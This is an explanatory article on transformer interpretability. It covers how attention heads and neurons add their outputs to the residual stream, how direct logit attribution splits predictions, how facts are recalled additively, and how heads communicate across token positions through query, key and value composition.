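# How transformer components produce an output together: parallel contributions and communication between token positions

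## Components, token positions and the three ways two components can be related

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Many components of the network contribute to this prediction. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is small enough to analyze in detail, has 144 attention heads and 36,864 neurons, and all of them run at every token of the text.

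Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from these internal computations, and much of this work is finding out how the components combine. Two attention heads can raise the score of the right answer independently. Alternatively, one head can write information at a token position where the other reads it, so that removing the first changes what the second does. Observing only that both heads are active on the same texts isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

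### From tokens to logits

The model first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. In GPT-2 small this vector has 768 numbers, and the model adds a learned vector that marks the token's position in the text. From then on, each token position keeps one running vector of that width. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all layers exchange information. A text of ten tokens has ten residual streams.

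Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer holds the heads, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) holds the neurons. In GPT-2 they run one after the other. If $x_i$ is the stream at position $i$ when it enters a layer, the layer computes

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x_1,\dots,x_i)$$

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \sum_u \text{neuron}_u(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

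Each component reads the stream by multiplying it by fixed weights, and writes by adding a vector of the same width back in. No component overwrites anything, so the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus every write up to that point. Elhage and colleagues say that information stays in the stream unless a later component removes it by writing its negative, and they report hints that some heads and neurons do this.

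Adding components' outputs together makes causes harder to trace. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that addition keeps the total but discards how much each component contributed. A later component therefore receives the total without a record of which components produced which parts of it.

An attention head moves information between positions. At position $i$ it computes

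$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. The head computes a query from the stream at $i$ and a key from the stream at $j$, and the better they match, the larger the weight. The matrix $W_{OV}$ picks out part of the stream at $j$ and turns it into the vector that the head adds at $i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that the mathematics lets us study which position the head reads separately from what it copies from there. The model recomputes the weights for every text, but $W_{OV}$ stays fixed after training. In GPT-2 small, $W_{OV}$ has rank at most 64, so everything a head copies from the 768-dimensional stream has to pass through 64 dimensions.

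A neuron is simpler, with one read direction $r$ and one write direction $w$, both vectors of the same dimension as the stream. It takes the dot product $r \cdot x_i^{\text{mid}}$, applies a non-linear function $g$, and adds $g(r \cdot x_i^{\text{mid}})\, w$ to the stream at the same position. A common choice for $g$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each layer, four times the dimension of the stream.

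In an invented example of one layer, each stream is two numbers wide, and the streams at three positions hold (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). At the third position, a head has attention weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and copies what it reads unchanged, so it writes 0.1·(1, 0) + 0.8·(0, 2) + 0.1·(1, 1) = (0.2, 1.7). The stream there becomes (1.2, 2.7). A ReLU neuron with read direction (0, 1) and write direction (1, 0) then reads 2.7 and adds (2.7, 0), making the stream (3.9, 2.7). Of the 2.7 that the neuron read, 1 was in the stream before the layer began and 1.7 came from the head, including 1.6 from the second position.

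After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Since this step is also linear, apart from normalisation, each logit is a sum of contributions from the individual components. A model with only an embedding and an unembedding, and no layers between them, could predict only from the current token, because attention heads are the only components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Elhage and colleagues give "Barack" followed by "Obama" as an example of the regularities that this direct path captures.

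Layer normalisation rescales the stream before each read. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) shows that the fixed part of this operation can be folded into the reader's weights. The remaining part is a single scale factor per position, which depends on the whole stream. This factor does not change which writer reaches a given reader most strongly, but because of it, a very large write by one component weakens the reading of all the others. Even components with no other link are therefore not perfectly independent.

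Newer models modify the standard components. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list variants including the gated MLPs of Llama 3, where each neuron multiplies two readings of the stream instead of using one, and the mixture-of-experts layers of DeepSeek-V3, which run only some of their neurons for each token. These variants still add their outputs to the stream. Authors also differ in what they count as one component. *Weight Patching* (2026) works with single heads and single neurons, the finest of the usual divisions. Liang and colleagues treat a layer's whole feed-forward network as one component, which leaves the parallel contributions of its neurons undistinguished.

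### Which component can read which

A component can read a write only from a later sublayer, and only at the same token position or a later one.

The condition on sublayers follows from the order of computation. In GPT-2, a head in layer 3 can feed the neurons of layer 3 and everything in later layers. A neuron in layer 3 can feed only later layers, because the MLP comes last in its layer. Heads in the same layer all read from the same streams and never receive each other's output, and the same is true of neurons in the same MLP. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that additive writing lets a component influence any downstream component, including those in non-adjacent layers. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. By Wang's count, one head can read the other's output in 9,504 of them, so the condition excludes only the 792 pairs within a layer.

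The condition on positions follows from the two formulas above. Neurons read only their own position, while heads read the current position and earlier ones, so only heads carry information between tokens, and they carry it forwards. Both conditions must hold, so a layer-3 head at the sixth token cannot read what a layer-10 component writes at the fifth, even though the head is at a later position. Liang and colleagues state the general proposition that the residual stream is the only channel between components across layers and positions. They exclude some designs, such as models whose layers share keys and values directly or keep several residual streams per position.

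Some models change the order within a layer. *Pythia* (2023), the paper behind a family of open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters built for research, describes an architecture that runs attention and MLP side by side. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) gives the formula:

$$x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}_1(x)) + \text{FF}(\text{LN}_2(x))$$

LN stands for layer normalisation and FF for the MLP. Both sublayers get the same $x$, so neither receives the other's output. The motive was speed, as an earlier implementation had gained 15% in throughput this way. In the two-number example, the neuron would receive 1 instead of 2.7, and the vector after the layer would be (2.2, 2.7). Pythia-160m has as many heads and neurons as GPT-2 small. Wang's counting formula shows that the side-by-side layout removes 442,368 of the 2,875,392 possible links from a head to a neuron, namely all those within the same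 layer.

Engineers call such layers parallel, referring to how their components are connected, which is fixed for the whole model. Parallel contributions are different, and components make them in GPT-2 as much as in Pythia.

### Contribution and communication

If each word in the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" counts as one token, "Tower" is at position 3, "of" is at position 8, and the model predicts the ninth token. The following example illustrates the possible routes, which a particular model may or may not use.

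A component makes a **parallel contribution** when it adds to an output directly, rather than through the other components under study. At "of", one head might add a vector that raises the logit of "Paris", while a neuron that doesn't read that vector raises the logits of city names in general. Removing either one leaves the other's addition unchanged, apart from the shared scale factor.

**Same-position communication** occurs when a component writes at a token position and a component in a later sublayer reads that write at the same position. In the two-number example, the neuron read the head's 1.7 in this way.

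In **token-mediated communication**, a component writes at one position and a later attention head at another position reads what it wrote. For example, a neuron at "Tower" might write information about Paris, which a head at "of" then copies to its own position. The second component must be an attention head because neurons read only from their own position.

| Relation | Route |
|---|---|
| Parallel contribution | A at "of" → logits; B at "of" → logits |
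| Same-position communication | A at "of" → stream of "of" → B at "of" |
| Token-mediated communication | A at "Tower" → stream of "Tower" → head B at "of" |
| Shared source, no exchange | source → A; source → B; nothing from A to B |

Only the residual stream at "of" enters the unembedding for this prediction. Whatever the model computes at "Tower" can therefore affect the answer only if attention heads move it to "of". Parallel contributions to a logit all happen at the last position, but many of them carry information from other positions.

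A pair of components can have more than one of these relations, because each relation is a property of a route. A head's write at "of" may raise the logit of "Paris" and also activate a later neuron, so the head and neuron are related by both parallel contribution and same-position communication. The same head also runs at every token of every text, so two heads may communicate on one prompt and only contribute in parallel on the next.

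The identity of the reader does not settle the matter either. A head forms its query from the stream at its own position. If an earlier component wrote there and so changed where the head looks, that is same-position communication, even though the result is a read from a different token. (Whether a write enters a head's query, its key or the content it copies is a further distinction, which researchers call query, key and value composition.)

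One component can communicate with another only if the order permits it and the first writes along a direction that the second reads. The neuron in the example reads only the second number of the stream, so a write of (5, 0) at its position would not change its reading, before normalisation.

### Shared sources and correlated activity

Two components can also respond to the same thing without exchanging anything. If we add a second neuron to the example layer with the same read direction, (0, 1), and any write direction, both neurons will have an activity of 2.7. Their activities will also be equal on every other text, so they are perfectly correlated. But neither can read the other's output, because they are in the same sublayer.

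The ordering rule can identify such a case within a layer but not across layers. If a neuron in layer 4 and a neuron in layer 9 both become active at "Tower", the later one may be reading what the earlier one wrote, or both may be reading the token's embedding, which is still in the stream. The embedding is a plausible common source for many components. Wang compared the weights of GPT-2 small with randomly oriented ones and found that the heads and neurons of every layer read the embedding more strongly than expected by chance. For neurons, this effect grows with depth. The share of neurons that read the embedding more strongly than chance, minus the share that read it less strongly, rises from 8% in the first layer to 88% in the last.

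Two components' activity can be correlated in every row of the table. Parallel contributors are correlated if the same texts activate both, and a reader is correlated with its writer because the write drives the reader's activity. Removing A's write while leaving the source unchanged would distinguish communication from a shared source, because B would change only if it was reading A.

Wang picked out pairs of neurons in which the earlier neuron's write direction lies close to the later one's read direction (a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value) and measured their activity on ordinary text. GPT-2 small has 2,066 such pairs. Their median absolute correlation was 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. Communication would produce such a correlation, and together with the matching directions it is decent evidence that something links these neurons. But a common source could also drive both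 neurons in a pair, and Wang describes his map as one of potential connections, so it does not show that a coupled pair communicates on a given input.

A low correlation doesn't prove that two components are separate either. Researchers usually compare two components at the same token, but in token-mediated communication the writer is active at "Tower" and the reader at "of", so a token-by-token comparison can miss the link.

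In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) clustered heads that tend to be active together, then disabled each group and compared the damage with that from disabling matched random groups. In Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, two models of about a billion parameters, disabling the clustered groups did more damage. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, the clustering signal was 3.05 standard deviations above that of random groupings, but disabling the group improved the model's predictions. Xu concludes that such clusters are candidate circuits that need confirming. Even where disabling a group does more damage, the result doesn't show whether its heads communicate, because disabling heads that add to the same logit without reading one another's output would also do damage.

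## Independent contributions that add up at the output

Every component adds its output to the residual stream, and the step from the final stream to the logits is almost linear. Researchers can therefore split a candidate token's logit into the amounts each component added, a method called direct logit attribution. It shows which components contribute to a prediction, but not where their information came from.

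### Splitting a logit

Let $x$ be the residual stream at the last token position after the last layer. It equals the embedding $e$ plus the output vectors $o_c$ of all the components at that position. The model normalises this stream before the unembedding. One can merge the fixed part of that step with the unembedding, as with any other reader's weights, which leaves only a division by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the stream's numbers. If $\tilde u_t$ is the resulting direction for token $t$ and $b_t$ a constant, the logit is

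$$\ell_t = \frac{\tilde u_t \cdot x}{\sigma} + b_t = \frac{\tilde u_t \cdot e}{\sigma} + \sum_c \frac{\tilde u_t \cdot o_c}{\sigma} + b_t$$

Each term under the summation sign is one component's direct contribution to the logit of $t$.

In the two-number example of the previous section, the stream at the third position started at (1, 1), the head added (0.2, 1.7) and the neuron added (2.7, 0). If we ignore normalisation and give some token the direction (1, 0), its logit is 3.9. The starting stream contributes 1, the head 0.2 and the neuron 2.7. But the neuron wrote 2.7 because it read 2.7, and 1.7 of that came from the head. Without the head, the neuron would write 1 and the logit would be 2, so removing the head lowers the logit by 1.9, although the head's direct contribution is 0.2.

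A component can be important even if its direct contribution is small. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which traces sign errors in language models' mathematics, reports an extreme case in a Gemma model. Some late heads had a direct contribution of zero, but disabling them changed how far the sign the model wrote led the other sign, because later MLPs use the heads' output.

### What freezing the normalisation assumes

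The terms add up exactly to the logit because $\sigma$ is the value the model computed on this text. Researchers call keeping this value fixed while examining one component "freezing the normalisation". This becomes an assumption only when someone treats a term as the amount the logit would lose without that component, because removing $o_c$ from the final stream also changes $\sigma$, which rescales the other components' contributions.

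In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error that normalisation causes when a logit is attributed to individual attention heads. For each head of GPT-2 small, they subtracted the head's output from the final stream, normalised again, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the attribution. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error was 49% of the average effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. They then fine-tuned the model while replacing its normalisation layers one at a time with fixed linear steps. The resulting model had zero error and a loss on web text of 3.08, against 3.01 for a model fine-tuned equally long with normalisation.

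Even when the error is half the effect, some of it may be harmless. A change in $\sigma$ multiplies all logits by nearly the same factor, and raw logits can be large numbers that mean little by themselves. Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a single-author preprint from September, gives −77.8 as a typical raw logit of the predicted token in GPT-2. If removing a component shrinks $\sigma$ by 1%, that logit falls by about 0.8 regardless of what the component wrote, but a gap of 3 between two tokens' logits changes by only 0.03. Attributions are therefore safer for the difference between two tokens, or for a token's lead over the vocabulary average, than for a raw logit.

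*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) goes further and leaves the final normalisation out of its scores. The justification is that in the models it covers (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3), normalisation scales every head's contribution by roughly the same factor at each predicted token, so omitting it would leave the ranking of heads mostly intact. The paper treats this as an approximation and checks it with a tuned lens, a trained translation from an earlier layer's residual stream to the output, because the plain readout is biased for heads in early layers.

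### Adding logits multiplies odds

The softmax function makes each token's probability proportional to $e^{\ell_t}$. For two tokens $a$ and $b$, the odds are

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{\ell_a - \ell_b}$$

If a component contributes $d_a$ to the first token's logit and $d_b$ to the second's, it multiplies the odds of the first token relative to the second by $e^{d_a - d_b}$. A component that adds the same amount to every logit therefore leaves the output probabilities unchanged.

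Suppose the text is "The Colosseum is in the country of" and two components contribute the invented amounts below. The first component responds to the Colosseum and the second to the request for a country.

| | Rome | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Second component | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Italy ranks first only when the two components' contributions are added. If the vocabulary contained only Rome, Italy and Spain, the first component alone would give Rome 71%, Italy 26% and Spain 4%, and the second alone would give Rome 4%, Italy 26% and Spain 71%. Together they would give Italy 58% and the other two 21% each. The first component multiplies the odds of Italy against Rome by $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and the second multiplies them by $e^{2}$, or 7.4, so the combined odds are 2.7 to 1 in favour of Italy.

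Multiplying the two probability distributions favours a token that both components support moderately over tokens that only one of them supports strongly, so components that would each get the answer wrong can get it right together. Averaging the distributions would instead leave Italy last, at 26%, with Rome and Spain at 37% each. The one-layer model described under "Comparing token association scores" works in the same way, with separate paths that each favour a wrong token.

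### Factual recall as a sum

The best-known evidence that language models add up independent contributions comes from *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023). The paper calls a computation additive if it meets three conditions. Several components must independently and directly raise the correct token's logit relative to the average logit. The components must differ meaningfully in which tokens they promote, so two copies of one component don't count. Their sum must favour the correct answer even where single components do not. The paper illustrates this with a test for divisibility by 6. One circuit adds 1 for even numbers, another adds 1 for multiples of 3, and only multiples of 6 pass a threshold of 1.5.

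They wrote 106 prompts over ten relations, such as "Fact: Tom Brady plays the sport of", and studied them mainly in Pythia-2.8b. They kept only prompts for which the right answer had one of the ten highest logits, usually the highest. For each prompt they also listed other facts about the subject (for the Colosseum, "Rome" or "ancient") and other answers of the requested kind ("Greece" or "Egypt"). Without these lists, a component that extracts facts about the Colosseum would look the same as one that promotes every country.

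To separate the two sources of information, they split each head's contribution by the token it came from. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so the part of its contribution to token $t$ that comes from position $j$ is

$$d_t(j) = \frac{a_{ij}\;\tilde u_t \cdot W_{OV}\,x_j}{\sigma}$$

where $i$ is the last position, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $x_j$ is the stream at $j$ as the head receives it. Chughtai and colleagues summed these parts over the subject tokens and over the relation tokens ("is in the country of"). If the subject part was on average more than ten times the relation part, they called the head a subject head for that relation, and in the reverse case a relation head. All others are mixed heads. They did not separate individual neurons and treated the MLP layers as wholes.

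| Mechanism | What it raises | Share of the correct logit, all relations | Rise in loss without its direct path, "is in the country of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the subject | 18% | 250% |
| Relation heads | Many answers of the requested kind | 24% | 710% |
| Mixed heads | Both | 27% | 375% |
| MLP layers | Many answers of the requested kind | 30% | 207% |

Subject heads promote the same facts whatever relation follows. A head that extracts "basketball" from "Michael Jordan" does so even when the text continues "is from the country of". Relation heads don't single out the right answer. For a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the strongest relation head promoted "territory", "territories" and "countries" most, and "France" came eleventh. The summed MLP output for the same prompt promoted Niger, Burkina Faso and Georgia.

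The Colosseum prompt is a real case like the invented example. One mixed head, head 8 of layer 26 (L26H8), contributed 1.21 to "Rome" and 1.07 to "Italy". Another, L23H22, contributed 1.26 to "Italy" and 0.94 to "Rome". Italy ranked first in the model's final output, Albania second and Rome third, as expected if the model adds facts about the Colosseum to a general push towards countries. Contributions can also add up inside a single head. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", what L22H15 read from the relation tokens contributed more to "games" (1.08) than to "basketball" (1.03). Adding what it read from the subject raised "basketball" to 1.43 and "games" to 1.35.

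The losses in the table come from removing only the direct path from a group of components to the logits, so nothing else in the model could react. The loss rose for every group in all eight relations with reported losses, by between 11% and 714%. For countries, removing the relation heads' direct path raised the loss from 0.51 to about 4.1, which means the right answer's typical probability fell from about 60% to under 2%. This was the largest increase, even though the relation heads have no information about the subject. Presumably "Rome" and other facts about the subject get higher logits than the right country when the logits for countries are raised less.

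If we measure only the difference between the model's scores for "Italy" and "Spain", we miss any component that raises the scores of all countries equally. Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of a well-known study of GPT-2 small, in which the model has to complete a sentence with one of two names. The study measured the difference between the two names' scores, so it didn't explain why the model predicts a name at all.

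Chughtai and colleagues tested how independent the contributions are by replacing the outputs of the top five relation heads with those from a prompt about a different subject. For sports, the model did no worse on average, and for countries the gap between the two subjects' answers shrank slightly, so these heads hardly depend on the subject. The separation was less clean in the larger Pythia-6.9b, where a head reading only the relation tokens promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When they blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head promoted the same set of sports regardless of the subject. Facts about the subject had therefore already moved to the relation tokens, and splitting a head's output by source token attributes such facts to the relation.

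In Pythia-2.8b they found signs of the same leak in mixed heads, but the evidence is uneven. Across 18 combinations of head and prompt, a similar block pushed the right answer down the relation part's ranking by 167 places on average. That average falls to 9 places without one combination, in which the answer ranked below 22,000th anyway.

The study has other limits, most of which Chughtai and colleagues state themselves. The prompts are few and cover only facts with short, clear-cut answers, the tenfold boundary between head types is somewhat arbitrary, and the shares in the table leave out several components that lowered the correct logit. They also only speculate about why a model would work this way. They suggest that summing several shallow circuits takes fewer consecutive steps than one precise lookup, and that small increases in the logits of wrong answers do little harm as long as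 the correct answer's logit ends up well above them.

Chughtai and colleagues also found all three types of head in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) treats additive combination as an established part of how models recall facts. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) extends the additive account to facts that change over time, using prompts that name a year. In four open-weight models, the year affected the answer by two routes. It changed the information held at the subject's last token, which heads then read, and it reached the final position directly, where MLPs turned it into a preference for the answer that fits the year. The two routes' contributions added together, and both contributed on most prompts.

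Independent contributions can also produce an answer by elimination. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a model that places digits in a Sudoku-like grid. Individual heads specialise in particular rows, columns or boxes. Each lowers the logits of digits already in its region and raises those of missing digits. A digit can then have the highest logit because no head has suppressed it. The first condition for additivity requires only components that raise the correct logit, so it doesn't account for this suppression.

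### Parallel heads with a common source

Two subject heads that both promote "Italy" are parallel if neither needs the other's output, though both still depend on a lot of earlier processing. Chughtai and colleagues start from earlier findings that MLPs at the subject's last token add many facts about the subject to the residual stream there. Because the relation comes later in the prompt, these MLPs cannot select the fact the prompt asks for.

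A Google DeepMind team traced this step for athletes with two-token names. MLP layers 2 to 6 were enough to identify an athlete's sport from the name with 86% accuracy, when the options were American football, baseball and basketball. Cutting the paths between these layers clearly hurt performance, so they don't work only in parallel. One neuron in layer 5 was more active on baseball players, and replacing its output with an average raised the model's loss on those players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of the neuron's effect on the answer runs through head L16H20, which Chughtai and colleagues list as a subject head for sports.

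So the model performs several steps in sequence at the athlete's name, then transfers the result to the last position, and the contributions add up only there. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) locates the transfer by blocking attention from the last token to the subject and relation tokens. Blocking it in layers 10 to 20 badly damaged recall.

These contributions are therefore independent only in a narrow sense. If the MLPs at the name produce the wrong sport, all subject heads that read from the name will tend to copy the mistake, and adding their outputs makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. Relation heads in Pythia-2.8b hardly draw on the name, so they add something that another subject head cannot.

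The heads could also influence one another, because they all write at the last position and a later head forms its query from the residual stream there. Chughtai and colleagues found heads, such as L17H2, that attend more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city, so some information about the relation reaches their queries. They found only a few such heads, all concerned with countries.

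### How many components carry a prediction

Shares calculated for whole heads and MLP layers hide a lot of cancellation, because a layer's neurons make opposing contributions that cancel when summed. Oskin uses much smaller components, each either a single neuron or one of the 64 channels of an attention head's output. He trained a model with the layout of GPT-2 small, which has 46,080 such components, and computed each one's direct contribution to predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 30%. He then counted how many components, starting with the largest contribution, make up 90% of the total.

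The answer depends on what one takes as the total. If $\kappa_u$ is the contribution of component $u$, the three candidates are

$$N_{\text{net}} = \sum_u \kappa_u, \qquad N_{\text{pos}} = \sum_u \max(\kappa_u, 0), \qquad N_{\text{abs}} = \sum_u |\kappa_u|$$

Over 115 predictions, the median count was 53 with the net total, 11,974 with the positive total, and 23,971 with the absolute total. The model and the attributions were the same for all three totals.

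An invented example helps explain the gap. Suppose two components contribute 4 and 3, a hundred contribute 0.1 each, and another hundred contribute −0.1 each. The net total is 7, and the two large components are enough to reach 90% of it. The positive contributions total 17, and reaching 90% of that (15.3) takes 85 components. The absolute values total 27, and reaching 90% of that takes 175 of the 202 components.

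The absolute count measures how widely the model spreads its writing along a token's direction, for or against the token. It includes components that oppose the token, so it isn't the number that support it. The positive count excludes the opposing components but still includes positive contributions that they cancel. The net count is the smallest number of components whose contributions add up to 90% of the final score. The other components may still matter for more than the last 10%. In the invented case, 63 of the small positive components also add up to 90% of the net, and arithmetic alone can't determine whether they or the two large ones survive the cancellation.

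Oskin argues for the net count, saying that the opposing mass, a median of 20 times the net in this model, has little to do with the particular answer. He thinks it comes from the model moving and reorganising the contents of the stream. A fixed linear map of the incoming stream accounted for 74% of what a typical layer adds, whatever the model was about to predict. He also compared pairs of positions where the text ended in the same four tokens but the model confidently predicted different continuations. In at least 95% of pairs, the losing token still had a positive net score, and he found no components dedicated to suppressing it.

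His removal experiments are stronger evidence. Removing the top contributors under the net ranking changed the prediction, typically after 13 components, while removing equally many random ones almost never did. The net ranking also found components that matter specifically for the answer. When he removed 16 of them, the target's logit fell by 5.1 times the average change in other logits, against 2.9 times for the 16 largest in absolute value. (The logit fell by only about half of what the contributions add up to, because the remaining components react, as the section on backup components explains.)

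The net ranking is therefore a good way to find important components, but 53 isn't a fixed count of the components behind a prediction. Counting whole heads instead of channels reduces it to 24, and more confident predictions have lower counts. The net score also measures a token's lead over the vocabulary average, while the prediction depends on its lead over the closest competing tokens. In the paired positions, the losing token typically had 63% to 84% of the winner's net score, much as Spain has 3 against Italy's 4 in the worked example. The strongest promoters of the two tokens were mostly different components, so a list for the winner leaves out many that promoted the losing token.

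As in factual recall, few individual contributors align closely with the answer. Oskin compared what each one wrote with the direction that favors the predicted token. A typical contributor had an alignment of 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match, while their sum had an alignment of 0.45, about three times that of the best single contributor. He measured this on ordinary text, which suggests that summing partial contributions is common well beyond questions about countries and sports.

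### The smallest sets that reproduce a prediction

Oskin also asked how few components can produce a prediction without the others. He keeps a set of components at the last position, sets all others there to zero, and lets the kept ones recompute their outputs from what remains. The search starts with components whose removal changes the prediction. If this set doesn't produce the right token, the search adds back the components that supplied its members' missing input. Once the set produces the right token, the search removes any components it doesn't need.

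The search excluded 12% of the 150 predictions because the current token's embedding alone already gave the answer. It succeeded on 115 of the others, with a median of eight components. Eight random components never reproduced the token, and the eight largest direct contributors did so in only 7% of cases. Zeroing all the other components removes those that feed the largest contributors, which changes what the largest contributors write. A sufficient set therefore has to include some of the components that feed others, so its small size is not evidence that the prediction is a sum of eight independent contributions.

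This result also doesn't show that eight components could replace the model, because all other token positions run as normal and an attention channel in the set can bring in the results of everything computed there. The search checks each step against the known answer, so it shows only that such a set exists. Different starting points often lead to different sets.

Twelve models trained by other groups, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, gave the same broad picture. These are his medians for some of them:

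| Model | Net count | Absolute count | Smallest set found | Searches that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's own model | 53 | 23,971 | 8 | 115 of 150 |
| GPT-2 124M | 81 | 21,390 | 6 | 131 of 150 |
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 16 | 141 of 150 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 208 | 66,695 | 2 | 134 of 150 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 4 | 102 of 150 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 2 | 47 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 2 | 32 of 60 |

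The net count and the smallest sufficient set measure different things. OPT has the lowest net count of the twelve models and the largest sufficient set, and Mistral has the highest net count and one of the smallest sets. The medians of two for the largest models are also somewhat uncertain. For Qwen2.5 7B, the search failed on nearly half of the predictions, and if those need more components, the median is too low. Pythia, the model in which Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found their additive mechanisms, is missing from the comparison because Oskin's method assumes that the MLP receives the output of attention in the same layer.

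## Communication between token positions through attention

The subject heads in Pythia-2.8b can promote "Italy" only because MLPs at the subject's last token have already written facts about the subject there. For this to work, a later head has to attend to the right position and copy the right part of the information there, and an earlier write can affect both.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose that in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a neuron at "Tower" adds a vector $w$ to the stream. A head in a later layer works at "of", the eighth token, with this query and, for each position $j$ up to its own, this key and value:

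$$q_8 = W_Q x_8, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the formulas for the match scores $s_j$, the attention weights $a_j$ and the vector that the head adds at "of":

$$s_j = \frac{q_8 \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}, \qquad \text{head}(8) = W_O \sum_j a_j v_j$$

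Here $d_h$ is the head's dimension (64 in GPT-2 small), and $W_O W_V$ is the matrix $W_{OV}$ from the first section.

The neuron's write adds $W_K w$ to the key at "Tower" and $W_V w$ to the value there. Suppose all eight scores would otherwise be 0, giving each position a weight of 1/8. If the change in the key raises the score of "Tower" by 3, its weight becomes 0.74, and the head adds $0.74\,W_{OV}w$ at "of". If the write had not affected the key, the head would have added only $\frac{1}{8}W_{OV}w$.

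Since the attention weights sum to one, a higher score at one position lowers the weights of all the others. A component that writes at "city" can therefore reduce how much information moves from "Tower" to "of" without changing anything at "Tower".

### Query, key and value composition

Elhage and colleagues classify these exchanges by which input of the later head the earlier write enters. Let $p_i$ be what an earlier component wrote at the head's own position $i$, the destination, and $p_j$ what it wrote at the source position $j$. The rest of the two streams is $x_i$ and $x_j$. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, the score before scaling is

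$$(x_i + p_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(x_j + p_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK}x_j + \underbrace{p_i^\top W_{QK}x_j}_{\text{query}} + \underbrace{x_i^\top W_{QK}p_j}_{\text{key}} + \underbrace{p_i^\top W_{QK}p_j}_{\text{both}}$$

and value composition is the term $a_{ij}W_{OV}\,p_j$ in the head's output.

| Composition | Where the earlier component wrote | What it changes | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Destination | Where the head looks | Same-position communication |
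| Key | Source | Where the head looks | Token-mediated communication |
| Value | Source | What the head copies | Token-mediated communication |

Query composition counts as a same-position exchange because the write itself never crosses between positions. (If a head attends to its own position, source and destination coincide and all three kinds are same-position exchanges.)

One write can enter both the key and the value, as in the "Tower" example. It can also enter only the key, in which case the head uses it to find a position and then copies something else from there.

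Value composition is mathematically the simplest of the three. If we fix all attention weights at their values from one run, the logits of an attention-only model become a linear function of its input tokens, and two heads linked through values behave like one combined head. Elhage and colleagues note that query and key composition can't be simplified this way because they change the attention weights themselves. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) scores all three kinds from the weights alone, and *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) removes them one at a time in tiny models. Later sections cover both approaches.

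### Paths through two layers

In a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, one can write out every route from the input to the logits. Let $e_j$ be the embedding at position $j$, $W_U$ the unembedding, $g$ a first-layer head and $h$ a second-layer head. Ignoring normalisation, the logits at position $n$ are

$$W_U\Big[\,e_n + \sum_g\sum_j a^g_{nj}W^g_{OV}e_j + \sum_h\sum_j a^h_{nj}W^h_{OV}e_j + \sum_{h,g}\sum_{j,k} a^h_{nj}\,a^g_{jk}\,W^h_{OV}W^g_{OV}\,e_k\Big]$$

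The first term is the direct path, which takes the current token's embedding straight to the output. The two middle sums contain the single-head paths, one sum for each layer. The last sum contains the two-head paths, which represent value composition. With 12 heads per layer, the model has one direct path, 24 single-head paths and 144 two-head paths.

In direct logit attribution, a second-layer head's contribution includes its own single-head path and every two-head path that ends in it. A large direct contribution may therefore include information that a first-layer head moved from another token position.

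Elhage and colleagues call a path through two attention heads a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern, which is the product of the two heads' patterns. If both heads give the previous token a weight of 0.9, the virtual head gives the token two positions back a weight of 0.81. Elhage and colleagues often see heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two tokens back, and they suggest this may be because virtual heads already attend there.

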